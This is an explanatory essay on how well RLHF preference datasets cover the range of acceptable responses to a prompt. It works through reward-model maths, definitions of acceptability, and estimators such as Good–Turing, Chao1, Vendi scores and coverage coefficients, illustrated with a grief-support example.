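# Coverage of Acceptable Responses in Preference Datasets for Reward Modelling

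## What would it mean for a preference dataset to cover the acceptable responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when they can recognise a good answer but cannot write a rule for identifying one, as with tact or tone. The judgments are stored in a *preference dataset*, a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which one an annotator preferred. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these preferences to score responses, and the scores guide the language model's training.

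Annotators can only compare the responses they are shown, so their comparisons cannot show the worth of a good kind of answer that is never included. *Coverage* is the extent to which the responses in a dataset include the different kinds of acceptable response to its prompts. The main difficulty in applying this definition is deciding what counts as acceptable.

### From a prompt to a trained model

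Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the instruction-following model writes many responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. It defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, with some responses likely and others very rare. The later stages of training now include both RLHF and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

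In the second step, annotators need responses to compare, and these usually come from *temperature sampling*. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, while at one it draws from the probabilities unchanged. Running the model four times on the same prompt gives four responses, each generated independently. The *candidate set* is the group of responses to one prompt that an annotator chooses among. It usually contains at most four responses, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026).

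Their paper also gives an example in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want religious comfort, while others would want secular comfort, such as a reminder that healing takes time. Suppose all four candidate replies are secular. An annotator who hoped for religious comfort still has to choose one, perhaps the warmest. The dataset records this choice in the same form as one made by someone who wanted secular comfort. Hiring more annotators does not help, because even devout annotators shown the same four replies could only compare secular ones.

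This can happen even if the model can offer religious comfort. Suppose, for illustration, that it writes a religious reply to this prompt one time in fifty. About 92% of sets of four independently drawn candidates would then contain no religious reply ($0.98^4 \approx 0.92$). Candidates from real models tend to resemble one another, though how much has to be measured.

### What a comparison records

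Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If two of the secular replies have scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The model therefore predicts that the first reply will win about 73 comparisons in 100.

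A probability is appropriate here because people don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged the same pairs of responses in two sessions and preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, but this difference fits the formula, in which a wider gap between responses makes choices more consistent. People also disagree with each other. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an earlier figure of 73% agreement between annotators on general instruction-following tasks.

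To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss. With $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the annotator picked the reply that scored 1.5, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the annotator picked the other reply, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The religious reply is not part of this calculation. When the policy writes a religious reply, the reward model will score it using what it learned from other examples, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as extrapolation.

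The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 0.73 as −8.5 and −9.5. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. More data of the same kind will not fix this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the estimated scores approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but only up to an additive constant.

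### Preferred is not the same as acceptable

An *acceptable response* meets a stated standard of adequacy, whether or not it is anyone's favourite. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, model the standard as a threshold $C(x)$ that a response's score must exceed. The threshold depends on the prompt, and is higher for a factual question that demands precision than for a creative request where small errors do little harm.

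Consider again the replies scored 1.5 and 0.5. If the threshold is 0, both are acceptable. If it is 1, only the winner is. If it is 2, neither is, and the annotator has picked the better of two unacceptable replies. The preference probability is 0.73 in all three cases, because moving the threshold doesn't change the difference between the scores. We therefore can't tell from comparisons alone which case we are in. To locate the threshold, we have to ask annotators something more, for instance by giving them an option to reject all the candidates.

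Real annotation rules produce such cases. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) tell annotators to mark a response as "better" even if it is misleading or misses some of the instructions, provided that the other response is completely wrong or follows none of them. Annotators give the same mark to the clearer of two correct responses. Most people would find the winner unacceptable in the first case, while the loser in the second is acceptable. The two pairs look alike once a developer reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert writes that in preference data generally, the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

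One experiment suggests that the discarded information matters for training. *AIR* (2025) compared preference pairs with similar margins between winner and loser but different absolute quality, such as a pair rated 9 and 7 and a pair rated 3 and 1. Models trained on pairs whose winner rated 8 or more scored 9.35 points higher overall than those trained on pairs whose winner rated 6 or less. The experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reward models.

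Ratings would help because they provide an absolute judgment of each response, which comparisons lack. Lambert, for example, describes a simple five-point scale on which a 3 means acceptable but nothing special. But common practice is to train on the rankings and keep any ratings as metadata.

### Acceptable to whom?

The set of acceptable responses to a prompt depends on whose standard of adequacy is used. The standard might be that of the individual annotator, most people, an expert body or a written policy. The verdicts below are invented but plausible. The written norm in the last column has rules against presuming a user's religion and against unsafe advice.

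| Reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" | One devout annotator | Most people | Written norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healing takes time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comfort that assumes the user has faith | Yes | No | No |
| Asks whether faith is a help, and follows the user's lead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warm, and suggests a nightly whisky for sleep | No | Yes | No |
| A bare list of counselling services | No | No | Yes |

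Four versions of "healing takes time" count as one acceptable kind of reply under the second and third standards, and as none under the first. Anyone who claims that a dataset has good coverage therefore has to say which standard they mean.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) give the closest thing to a formal definition in the literature, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call an answer *correct* if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. Top-down limits, such as safety rules, may then remove some answers. The set of all reasonable answers to a query is its *Overton window*, named after the political science term for the range of ideas the public will tolerate.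 To find the window in practice, they propose asking a population for its answers, clustering these by meaning, and polling again on which clusters are reasonable, keeping those that reach a minimum level of support.

"Significant swaths" is a weaker requirement than "most", and the difference matters a lot for coverage. Suppose a third of people would welcome the reply that assumes faith. A candidate set without that reply has a gap if the cut-off for acceptability is 20%, but not if it is a majority. A majority standard therefore tends to exclude the responses whose absence a coverage measure is meant to detect.

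The population matters as much as the cut-off. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that any such claim must state whether success is defined by the preferences of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. They imagine two groups of equal size that prefer an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The pooled figure is 0.5, which describes neither group. If the option were the religious reply and the groups were two countries, a pooled poll would put the reply exactly at the cut-off for a majority, despite the clear difference in preference between the countries.

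*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that the edges of the Overton window are hard to determine, and proposes tying each viewpoint to a social role. For the grieving user, that might mean giving what a chaplain would say and what a bereavement counsellor would say, each labelled by role. This makes the standard more explicit, but somebody still has to choose the roles. Expert standards don't rely on opinion polls, but Sorensen and colleagues note that expert judgment may be difficult to scale, and that a badly drawn window can lend false balance to undeserving positions.

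### Prompts, responses and single right answers

Coverage of prompts is separate from coverage of responses. *AIR* treats a preference dataset as a combination of annotations, instructions (prompts) and response pairs, and a dataset can be rich in one of these and poor in another. For example, a dataset with no prompts about grief needs some, but if it already has ten thousand and every candidate response is secular, collecting more prompts would only add more secular responses.

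Size is therefore a poor measure of coverage. Shen and colleagues trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, small and old by present standards, on increasingly large portions of four public datasets. More data from the same source often did not improve performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and sometimes made it worse. They suggest that composition may matter more than scale. This result is consistent with a concern about coverage but does not test it, because the experiment did not vary which kinds of acceptable response were present.

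How much response coverage matters also depends on the task. If a prompt asks for 17 × 24, the only correct result is 408, and acceptable responses differ only in their working and wording. Lambert describes how developers build preference pairs automatically in such domains, with a correct answer as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected. The preference label then also shows which response is acceptable. Even in mathematics this applies only to the result, because a theorem may have several quite different proofs, and a dataset could contain just one of them.

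Open-ended prompts are common in preference datasets. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 25 pairs from each of six datasets and had three annotators sort them. Of the 150 prompts, 106 allowed several correct answers. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. These estimates had a correlation of 0.802 with the predictions of a then-popular reward model for prompts with a single correct answer, and 0.572 for the rest. Three people's guesses are only a rough measure of public preference. The weaker correlation is also not itself a result of missing responses, since the comparison used pairs in which both responses were present. It does show that reward modelling was already harder on the prompts with the most acceptable responses to cover.

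### Why the data need bad responses too

An ideal candidate set would include poor responses as well as acceptable ones, because a reward model has to score whatever the policy writes during training, and some of that will be poor. If annotators only compared good replies with other good replies, no term in the loss would lower the score of a cruel or dangerous reply. Lambert counts negative feedback, which shows a model what to avoid, among the things that distinguish RLHF from training only on examples of good answers.

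A dataset with high coverage can still include unacceptable responses. A collection of every conceivable reply to the grieving user would contain all the acceptable ones, but also many that are clearly unacceptable. Wu and Bodhwani similarly warn that model outputs can be diverse and still include viewpoints that the relevant population does not support. The data must therefore also allow a reward model to distinguish acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

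*AIR* found that pairs in which even the winner was poor did worst, which doesn't rule out including bad responses as losers. An unacceptable response is probably most useful when it loses to an acceptable one, and it matters which acceptable one. Suppose a dismissive reply ("everyone loses somebody, move on") loses many comparisons, all of them to secular replies. Those comparisons give the reward model good evidence that secular comfort beats dismissal, but they don't show whether religious comfort should rank above or below the dismissive reply.

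## How can coverage be measured?

Ideally, we would measure coverage by dividing the number of kinds of acceptable response in a dataset by the number that exist. Nobody has a full list of the acceptable responses to an open-ended prompt, so the available measures replace the second number with something else, such as a sample of what people write, the distances between the candidate responses, or the outputs of the trained policy. The same dataset can have high coverage by one measure and low coverage by another.

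### Comparing a dataset with what people write

The most direct approach is to ask many people to respond to a prompt, sort their responses into kinds, and check which kinds the dataset contains. Wu and Bodhwani give formulas for doing this with a model's outputs, and the same formulas work for a dataset. If $O_H$ is the set of kinds that people support and $O_D$ is the set of kinds in the dataset, then

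$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_D \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_D \cap O_H|}{|O_D|}.$$

Validity is there because a dataset could otherwise improve its coverage by including everything, good or bad.

Suppose 40 people each write the reply they would want to receive after saying "I'm struggling with a loss", and a researcher sorts the 40 replies into 18 kinds. Four common kinds account for 22 replies, four kinds appear twice each, and ten appear once each. Suppose the dataset's candidates for this prompt consist of the four common kinds and two kinds that none of the 40 people wrote. Coverage is then 4/18, or 22%, and validity is 4/6, or 67%. Weighting each kind by the number of people who wrote it raises coverage to 22/40, or 55%.

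The weighted figure is the share of people whose kind of reply is present, so it can be high even when most of the rare kinds are missing. The unweighted figure counts rare and common kinds equally, but it depends on how finely the researcher sorts replies. If she splits one of the common kinds into three, and the dataset contains all three, coverage rises from 22% to 30% (6/20) though the data hasn't changed.

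In *ProtoQA*, Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) built an early version of this measure for common-sense questions. They asked 100 crowdworkers each question, and two experts separately grouped the answers before agreeing on a final grouping. When asked to name something people usually do before leaving for work, 43 workers mentioned showering or cleaning, 30 mentioned breakfast, and a smaller group mentioned praying. The tested model gives a ranked list of answers, and each answer that matches a group scores points equal to that group's size. Each group counts only once, so a second way of saying "take a shower" adds no points.

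To keep scoring reliable, Boratko and colleagues dropped any question whose eight largest groups held fewer than 85 of the 100 answers. This rule makes sense for a quiz, but it removes the questions with many rare answers, where gaps in coverage are most likely. The grief prompt would have failed the test because its eight largest kinds hold only 30 of the 40 replies, or 75%.

Covering the common answers is also different from matching how often people give them. *Every Answer Matters* (2024) compared ProtoQA's scoring method with gold scores based on how closely a model's answer frequencies matched people's. Even with answer groups made by hand, the average rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.193 on ProtoQA's own questions.

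Longer responses are harder to sort because a single reply can express several views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) therefore breaks crowd responses into separate claims and checks how many a model's output covers. Measured coverage also depends on the level of detail. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared human-written and model-written book reviews, and GPT-4.1 covered at most 62.7% of the topics that human reviewers raised. Coverage of whole perspectives was considerably lower for every model tested.

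Coverage can also be measured without sorting the responses. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) convert every response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They count a human response as covered if at least one model output lies within a fixed distance of it. In their toy example, people suggest four uses for a rope: "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model that suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing covers three of the four.

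The most useful addition is a human baseline. A second group of people, equal in size to the first, also misses some of the first group's responses, so models shouldn't be expected to reach 100%. On a task that asks for unusual uses of objects, the second group covered 88.9% of the first group's responses, while five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters averaged 49.5% at a temperature of 1. These numbers depend heavily on the radius chosen. Averaged over two temperature settings, the models' coverage on this task was 20.5% of the human baseline with a small radius and 59.5% with a large one. It stayed below the baseline at every radius tested, so the finding that models cover less than people is more trustworthy than either percentage.

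All of these measures are limited by a reference set that contains only what the people in the sample thought of. Wu and Bodhwani recommend seeking views that are absent from common model outputs and recording who proposed and who validated each view.

Information retrieval researchers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. To measure how many of the relevant documents a search system finds, they would have to know all the relevant documents, and no one can read a collection of a million. The organisers of the TREC evaluations in the United States pooled the top results of many competing systems, had assessors judge the pool, and treated every document outside it as irrelevant. Researchers could then estimate how many relevant documents the pool had missed, either by judging further down each system's list and extrapolating from the rate at which new relevant documents appeared,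 or by judging a random sample of the remaining documents. If a one-in-ten sample contains six relevant documents, the estimate is that the pool missed 60.

Dataset builders can copy the pooling step by combining responses from many models and people before judging them. The random sample is harder to copy because it draws on documents outside the pool that already exist in the collection, and there is no such collection of unwritten responses.

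### Estimating the kinds that nobody has written yet

Ecologists face this version of the problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch. Their estimators rely on the rare species in the sample, because if many species appear only once, the sample probably missed others.

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next draw will be of a kind not yet seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines its Good–Turing estimate as the fraction of draws in the sample whose kind appears exactly once. Ten of the 40 replies about grief were the only one of their kind, so the next reply from the same population has an estimated 10/40, or 25%, chance of being of a new kind.

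This works because of a short piece of algebra, which *Forking* (2026) gives for the words that can follow a piece of text. Take a kind that has probability $p$. The chance that $n$ draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$, so it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected missing mass. The chance that it appears exactly once in $n+1$ draws is $(n+1)\,p(1-p)^n$. Dividing by $n+1$ gives the same quantity, and adding up over all kinds gives

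$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{kinds seen once in } n+1 \text{ draws}]}{n+1} = \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass after } n \text{ draws}].$$

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of kinds instead of their probability. If $k$ is the number of kinds seen, $f_1$ the number seen once and $f_2$ the number seen twice, then

$$\hat{S} = k + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 18 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 30.5.$$

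The researcher has therefore probably missed about 12 kinds. They make up 41% of the estimated kinds but only 25% of the probability, so each would appear in about one reply in fifty. The dataset's four common kinds are 22% of the observed kinds but only 13% of the estimated total.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses Good–Turing to derive another estimator, $kn/(n-f_1)$, which gives 24 kinds for the same 40 replies. This estimator in effect treats unseen kinds as if they were as common, on average, as seen ones. Unseen kinds are usually rarer, so 24 is probably too low. Statisticians generally treat Chao1 as a lower bound too.

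Forty replies are too few to guarantee an accurate Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the gap between the estimate and the true value. With 95% confidence, the gap after $n$ draws is at most $1/n + 2.42\sqrt{\ln(80)/n}$. For 40 draws this is 0.83, which barely narrows down a quantity between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.10 takes about 2,600 draws. However, the bound holds for every possible distribution, and typical errors are smaller. In simulations with 100 categories, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate tracked the true value closely and varied less with more observations.

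In practice, sorting may cause more error than sample size. Suppose a second researcher decides that four of the ten single replies form two matching pairs. There are now 16 kinds, including six seen once and six seen twice. The unseen share falls from 25% to 15%, and these two judgments cut the Chao1 estimate of the total by more than a third, from 30.5 to 19.

The direction of this error is predictable. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) points out that merging categories can only raise the counts, so coarse sorting gives a lower bound on the unseen share. Fine sorting has the opposite effect. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups language-model text by shared wording. This leaves paraphrases in separate groups, so the paper treats its curves as upper bounds on novelty. A careful audit would report results from both coarse and fine sorting.

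Several groups have applied these estimators to language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* uses them to count the distinct meanings a model might express in answer to a prompt, in order to measure its uncertainty. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, adapt them to cases with only a few responses per prompt by also using information about which responses imply one another. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) extrapolates how many more items of knowledge a model would produce if questioning continued. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) comes closest to preference data, estimating how many of the considerations behind people's preferences remain undiscovered. Nobody appears to have applied the estimators to the kinds of response in a preference dataset.

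One reason may be that candidate sets are small. If a set has four candidates of four different kinds, each kind appears only once, so the estimated unseen share is 100%. To get a useful estimate, a dataset builder would have to draw many more responses for at least some prompts.

A deeper problem is that the estimate describes only the source of the sample. If researchers draw 1,000 replies from a model that never offers religious comfort, the secular kinds will soon start repeating, and the estimated unseen share will approach zero. That estimate is correct for the model, but it is not evidence that the replies cover what people would accept.

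A second source helps estimate the total number of kinds of reply. Suppose a panel of chaplains and bereavement counsellors produces 15 kinds, and nine of them are among the 18 that the 40 people wrote. The people's list then contains 60% of the panel's kinds. If it also contains 60% of all kinds, the total is 18/0.6 = 30. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. It assumes the two sources are independent, so *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* calls for a second source that is decorrelated from the first. Two language models trained on similar text would be a poor choice because they would tend to find the same kinds, making the list look more complete than it is.

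### Measuring spread among the candidates

The cheapest measures use no reference set. They take the candidates themselves and calculate how different they are from each other.

In 2024, Shen and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the two responses in each pair were in four public preference datasets. Paired responses were much more alike in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where they came from models of one family, than in UltraFeedback. To test whether this mattered, they trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8. This often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

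Another method links any two responses whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then counts the separate groups. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this method to pools of 990 ideas. The human pool contained 98.8% unique concepts, compared with 36.6% to 56.1% for three language models with default prompts. Prompting a model to adopt different personas and reason step by step raised its percentage above the human pool's. However, a second embedding measure, based on each idea's similarity to the average of the others, still ranked the human pool first. A known weakness of the linking method is that if A resembles B and B resembles C, it puts all three in one group, even when A and C have little in common.

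The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, avoids the threshold. For $n$ responses, put the pairwise similarities in a matrix $K$ with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score can be read as an effective number of distinct responses. Four identical responses score 1, four with no similarity score 4, and two unrelated pairs of identical responses score 2.

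Varied wording can inflate any of these measures. Imagine four secular replies to the grieving user: a short poem, a list of tips, an anecdote and a single warm sentence. Because they look so different, suppose each pair has a similarity of 0.5. The Vendi score is then 2.93. Now imagine three secular replies in nearly the same words, with similarities of 0.9, and one religious reply with a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. The score is 2.10. The second set is the only one that includes religious comfort, and it scores lower. (The similarities are invented, but nothing in the formula prevents such a case.)

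An embedding reflects format and tone as well as substance. *More Is Not More* (2026) compared model-written paragraphs with group discussions between models, where phrases like "I agree with your point" would have distorted the comparison. It therefore used a language model to extract the individual opinions and embedded only those. This should also help with preference data, although the extraction step can go wrong. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that language models tend to overcount the distinct viewpoints in a text.

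Even a perfect measure of how much responses differ in content would not measure whether they are acceptable, because adding a cruel reply to the candidate set would raise the score.

### The coverage coefficient

Theorists of reinforcement learning use "coverage" in a different sense. They ask whether the training data include the responses that the policy will eventually write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, express this as a ratio. If $\mu(y \mid x)$ is the probability with which the dataset's source produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability for it, the *coverage coefficient* is

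$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

A coefficient of 1 means the policy never produces any response more often than the source did. A large coefficient means the policy relies on responses that were rare when the data were collected.

Suppose the source produces religious replies to the grief prompt 2% of the time, and after training the policy produces them 60% of the time, a ratio of 30. At a rate of 2%, only 7.8% of four-reply candidate sets include a religious reply, so annotators will rarely have compared the kind of reply that the policy now produces most often. Over 1,000 similar prompts with four draws each, we would expect about 80 religious replies, but most prompts would have none.

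The example groups replies into kinds, while the definition uses exact responses. The coefficient for exact responses must be at least as large as the one for kinds, because the ratio for a kind is an average of the ratios for the responses in it. It is often far larger, since any particular 200-word reply is very unlikely to be written. Grouping responses makes the coefficient usable, but again requires deciding how to sort them.

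Song and colleagues distinguish a global condition, which limits the ratio for every possible policy, from a local one, which limits it only for policies that stay close to the original model. The global condition is very demanding. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Moving religious replies from 2% to 60% requires a divergence of at least 1.68 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If training limited the divergence to 0.5 nats, the policy could write religious replies at most about 27% of the time, and the ratio for those replies would stay below 14. Developers usually penalise this divergence during training, so the local condition is closer to practice. Song and colleagues prove that the local condition is enough for RLHF to approach the best policy, while direct preference optimisation, which has no separate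 reward model, needs the global one.

The coefficient is hard to estimate when the source rarely or never produces a kind of response, which is when it matters most. If 40 draws from the source contain no religious reply, the true rate could be zero or as high as 7%, and the ratio could be anything from about 8 to infinity. Because the coefficient is a maximum, it is also sensitive to trivial cases. If the policy writes a response once in a thousand times and the source never writes it, the coefficient is infinite. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses a less sensitive version, which adds up the probability, under the policy, of all responses whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, so this rare response would add only 0.1%.

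The coefficient measures how well the data cover the policy, and therefore how much the reward model will have to extrapolate. The formula doesn't account for what people need or find acceptable. If neither the source nor the policy ever writes a religious reply, the coefficient can be a perfect 1 even though no devout user gets one.

### Borrowing benchmarks for model outputs

Researchers have built several tests of the range of a model's outputs, and some of them would work on candidate sets with little change.

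In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote 22 tasks, each with many correct answers that a program can check. They drew 100 completions per task from each model and reported the share that were valid, the share of valid ones that were unique, and the *yield*, which is the number of distinct valid completions. A high share of valid answers can come with a low yield. Given only a task description, the standard instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B mostly produced valid answers but repeated itself so much that its yield was 6.2 out of 100. A version trained for wider coverage had a yield of 40.5.

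For open-ended prompts, four annotators judged each of four completions, and a completion counted as valid if at least three accepted it. A classifier then removed duplicates. This procedure could be applied to a preference dataset with little change, since candidate sets also tend to have up to four responses. It would add a judgment of whether each response is acceptable, which comparisons lack. A yield of three out of four would show that the annotators had three different acceptable replies to choose from, but not how many kinds of acceptable reply exist.

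*Spectrum Tuning* also uses "coverage" to mean the total probability that a model gives to valid answers. A model that always gives the same valid answer would score 100% by this definition. Coverage figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers define the term in the same way.

Benchmarks of Overton pluralism do supply a denominator, the number of reasonable viewpoints on a question, and test how many of them a model represents. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each of them three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well responses from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers then identified viewpoints by grouping people by their voting patterns, which doesn't depend on an embedding. A viewpoint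 counts as covered if the people who hold it give the response an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

On gun control, for instance, the participants fell into six groups. A response that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. The same response would score 0.66 if the groups were weighted by size. The eight models averaged 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted.

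Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated the share of viewpoints that at least one of the eight responses covered. This is the measure we would want for a candidate set, where only one candidate needs to represent each view. The share was 0.687, so almost a third of the viewpoints were missing even with responses from eight different models, twice the usual number of candidates. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better.

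The figure may also overstate the gap. Most of the models failed to cover even the largest viewpoint on many questions, and the researchers suspect that ratings within large groups are noisy, since people who share a view can still disagree about whether a response represents it. Feeling represented is also a stricter test than finding a response acceptable. Someone with firm views on gun control might accept a fair summary of the debate that doesn't reflect their position.

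Surveys on this scale are expensive, so the same researchers had a language model predict the participants' ratings. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.88 with the human one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reused this approach with a modified judge prompt, and warns that its scores do not directly replace the original benchmark's. The benchmarks are also limited in whose views they include. In Wu and Bodhwani's review of 70 works up to October 2026, every eligible study of Overton pluralism used a general population as its reference, and none measured coverage within particular countries or subgroups.

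Another measure doesn't need sorting, thresholds or ratings. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trains a model on human responses and then measures how much probability it gives to held-out human responses. To compare datasets, a developer could train the same base model on the responses in each and see which version gives the held-out responses more probability. The measure is sensitive to reweighting. In the original experiments, giving extra weight to preferred responses lowered the probability in all four settings, and so did all forty random reweightings. But the result is a single average, so it wouldn't show which kinds of response were missing. A dataset would also score higher for resembling whatever people wrote, including the parts that other people would find unacceptable.

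### What a score can certify

These measures are better at proving a gap exists than at proving there is none. The table covers both uses of each measure.

| Measure | What a poor score shows | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recall against human responses | Particular kinds that people wrote are missing | Kinds that nobody in the sample thought of |
| Good–Turing and Chao1 | The source would produce more kinds if sampled further | Acceptable kinds that the source never produces |
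| Spread among candidates | The candidates largely repeat each other, if the embedding is sound | Whether they differ in substance, and whether people would accept them |
| Coverage coefficient | The policy often writes what the source rarely did | Acceptable kinds that neither of them writes |
| Yield of valid responses | Annotators had few different acceptable responses to compare | How many other acceptable kinds exist |
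| Overton coverage | Particular groups did not find their view in any response | Groups outside the survey |

A developer can still make a useful claim by combining measures and stating the population and the sorting rule. For the grief prompt, the claim might be that the dataset contains four of the 18 kinds of reply that 40 adults in one country wrote, and that roughly 15% to 25% of further replies from such people would fall outside those 18 kinds, depending on how finely the replies are sorted.

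## Do current datasets contain the full range of acceptable responses?

Current datasets probably don't contain the full range of acceptable responses, at least for open-ended prompts. Most of the evidence comes from studying what language models write, and only a little from examining the datasets. The evidence about models is still relevant because models wrote most of the responses in the best-known preference datasets.

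### What five datasets contain

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback uses an AI system to judge responses, which is cheaper than paying people. PRISM records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026). HelpSteer3-Preference's guidelines allow a misleading response to win if the other response is worse. Zhang and colleagues at Meta collected Community Alignment in 2025, using a method meant to widen the range of candidate responses.

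| Dataset | Source of the responses | Candidates per prompt | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Models of one family | 2 | 115 people, with a group of 28 doing most of the work |
| UltraFeedback | Several different models | Several | GPT-4 |
| PRISM | 21 models | Up to 4 in the first turn | 1,500 people |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Language models | 2 | People following written guidelines |
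| Community Alignment | One model, Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 3,603 people |

The datasets differ far more in size than in the number of responses annotators saw at a time. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons, PRISM has 27,172 and Community Alignment has 233,319, but annotators in all three saw at most four responses at once.

PRISM should be a favourable case because its participants talked about subjects on which values differ and its first-turn candidates came from many models. Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. From the second turn on, however, all the candidates come from whichever model the participant preferred in the first, so that choice narrows the range of responses for the rest of the conversation.

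### Where acceptable responses are lost

Some acceptable responses never reach an annotator. Others disappear later, when developers turn annotations into training pairs.

The number of candidates per prompt limits how many acceptable responses a dataset can cover. If a model writes one religious reply in fifty, as in the earlier example, a set of four replies will include at least one 7.8% of the time, and a pair will 4% of the time. An even chance of including one would require 35 independent draws, and few annotators would read that many.

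Adding models to the pool raises coverage only if the new ones produce the missing kind of response more often than the old ones did. If 21 models each offer religious comfort 2% of the time, a set with one response from each of four models has the same 7.8% chance of including it. If one model offers it 42% of the time and the other 20 never do, that model will be among the four chosen in 19% of sets, and about 8% of sets will include a religious reply. The results are close because coverage depends on the average rate across the pool, which is 2% in both cases.

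Filtering removes more responses. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) had a model answer each of 3,020 prompts three times, once each under instructions to be direct, cautious or strongly restrictive. Its experiments started from 481 pairs covering 356 of the prompts. Those pairs contain at most 962 of the 9,060 responses, so at least 89% are missing. The study was about safety labels and needed only a selected set, so other datasets may lose much less. It is unusual mainly because it records how many responses were lost.

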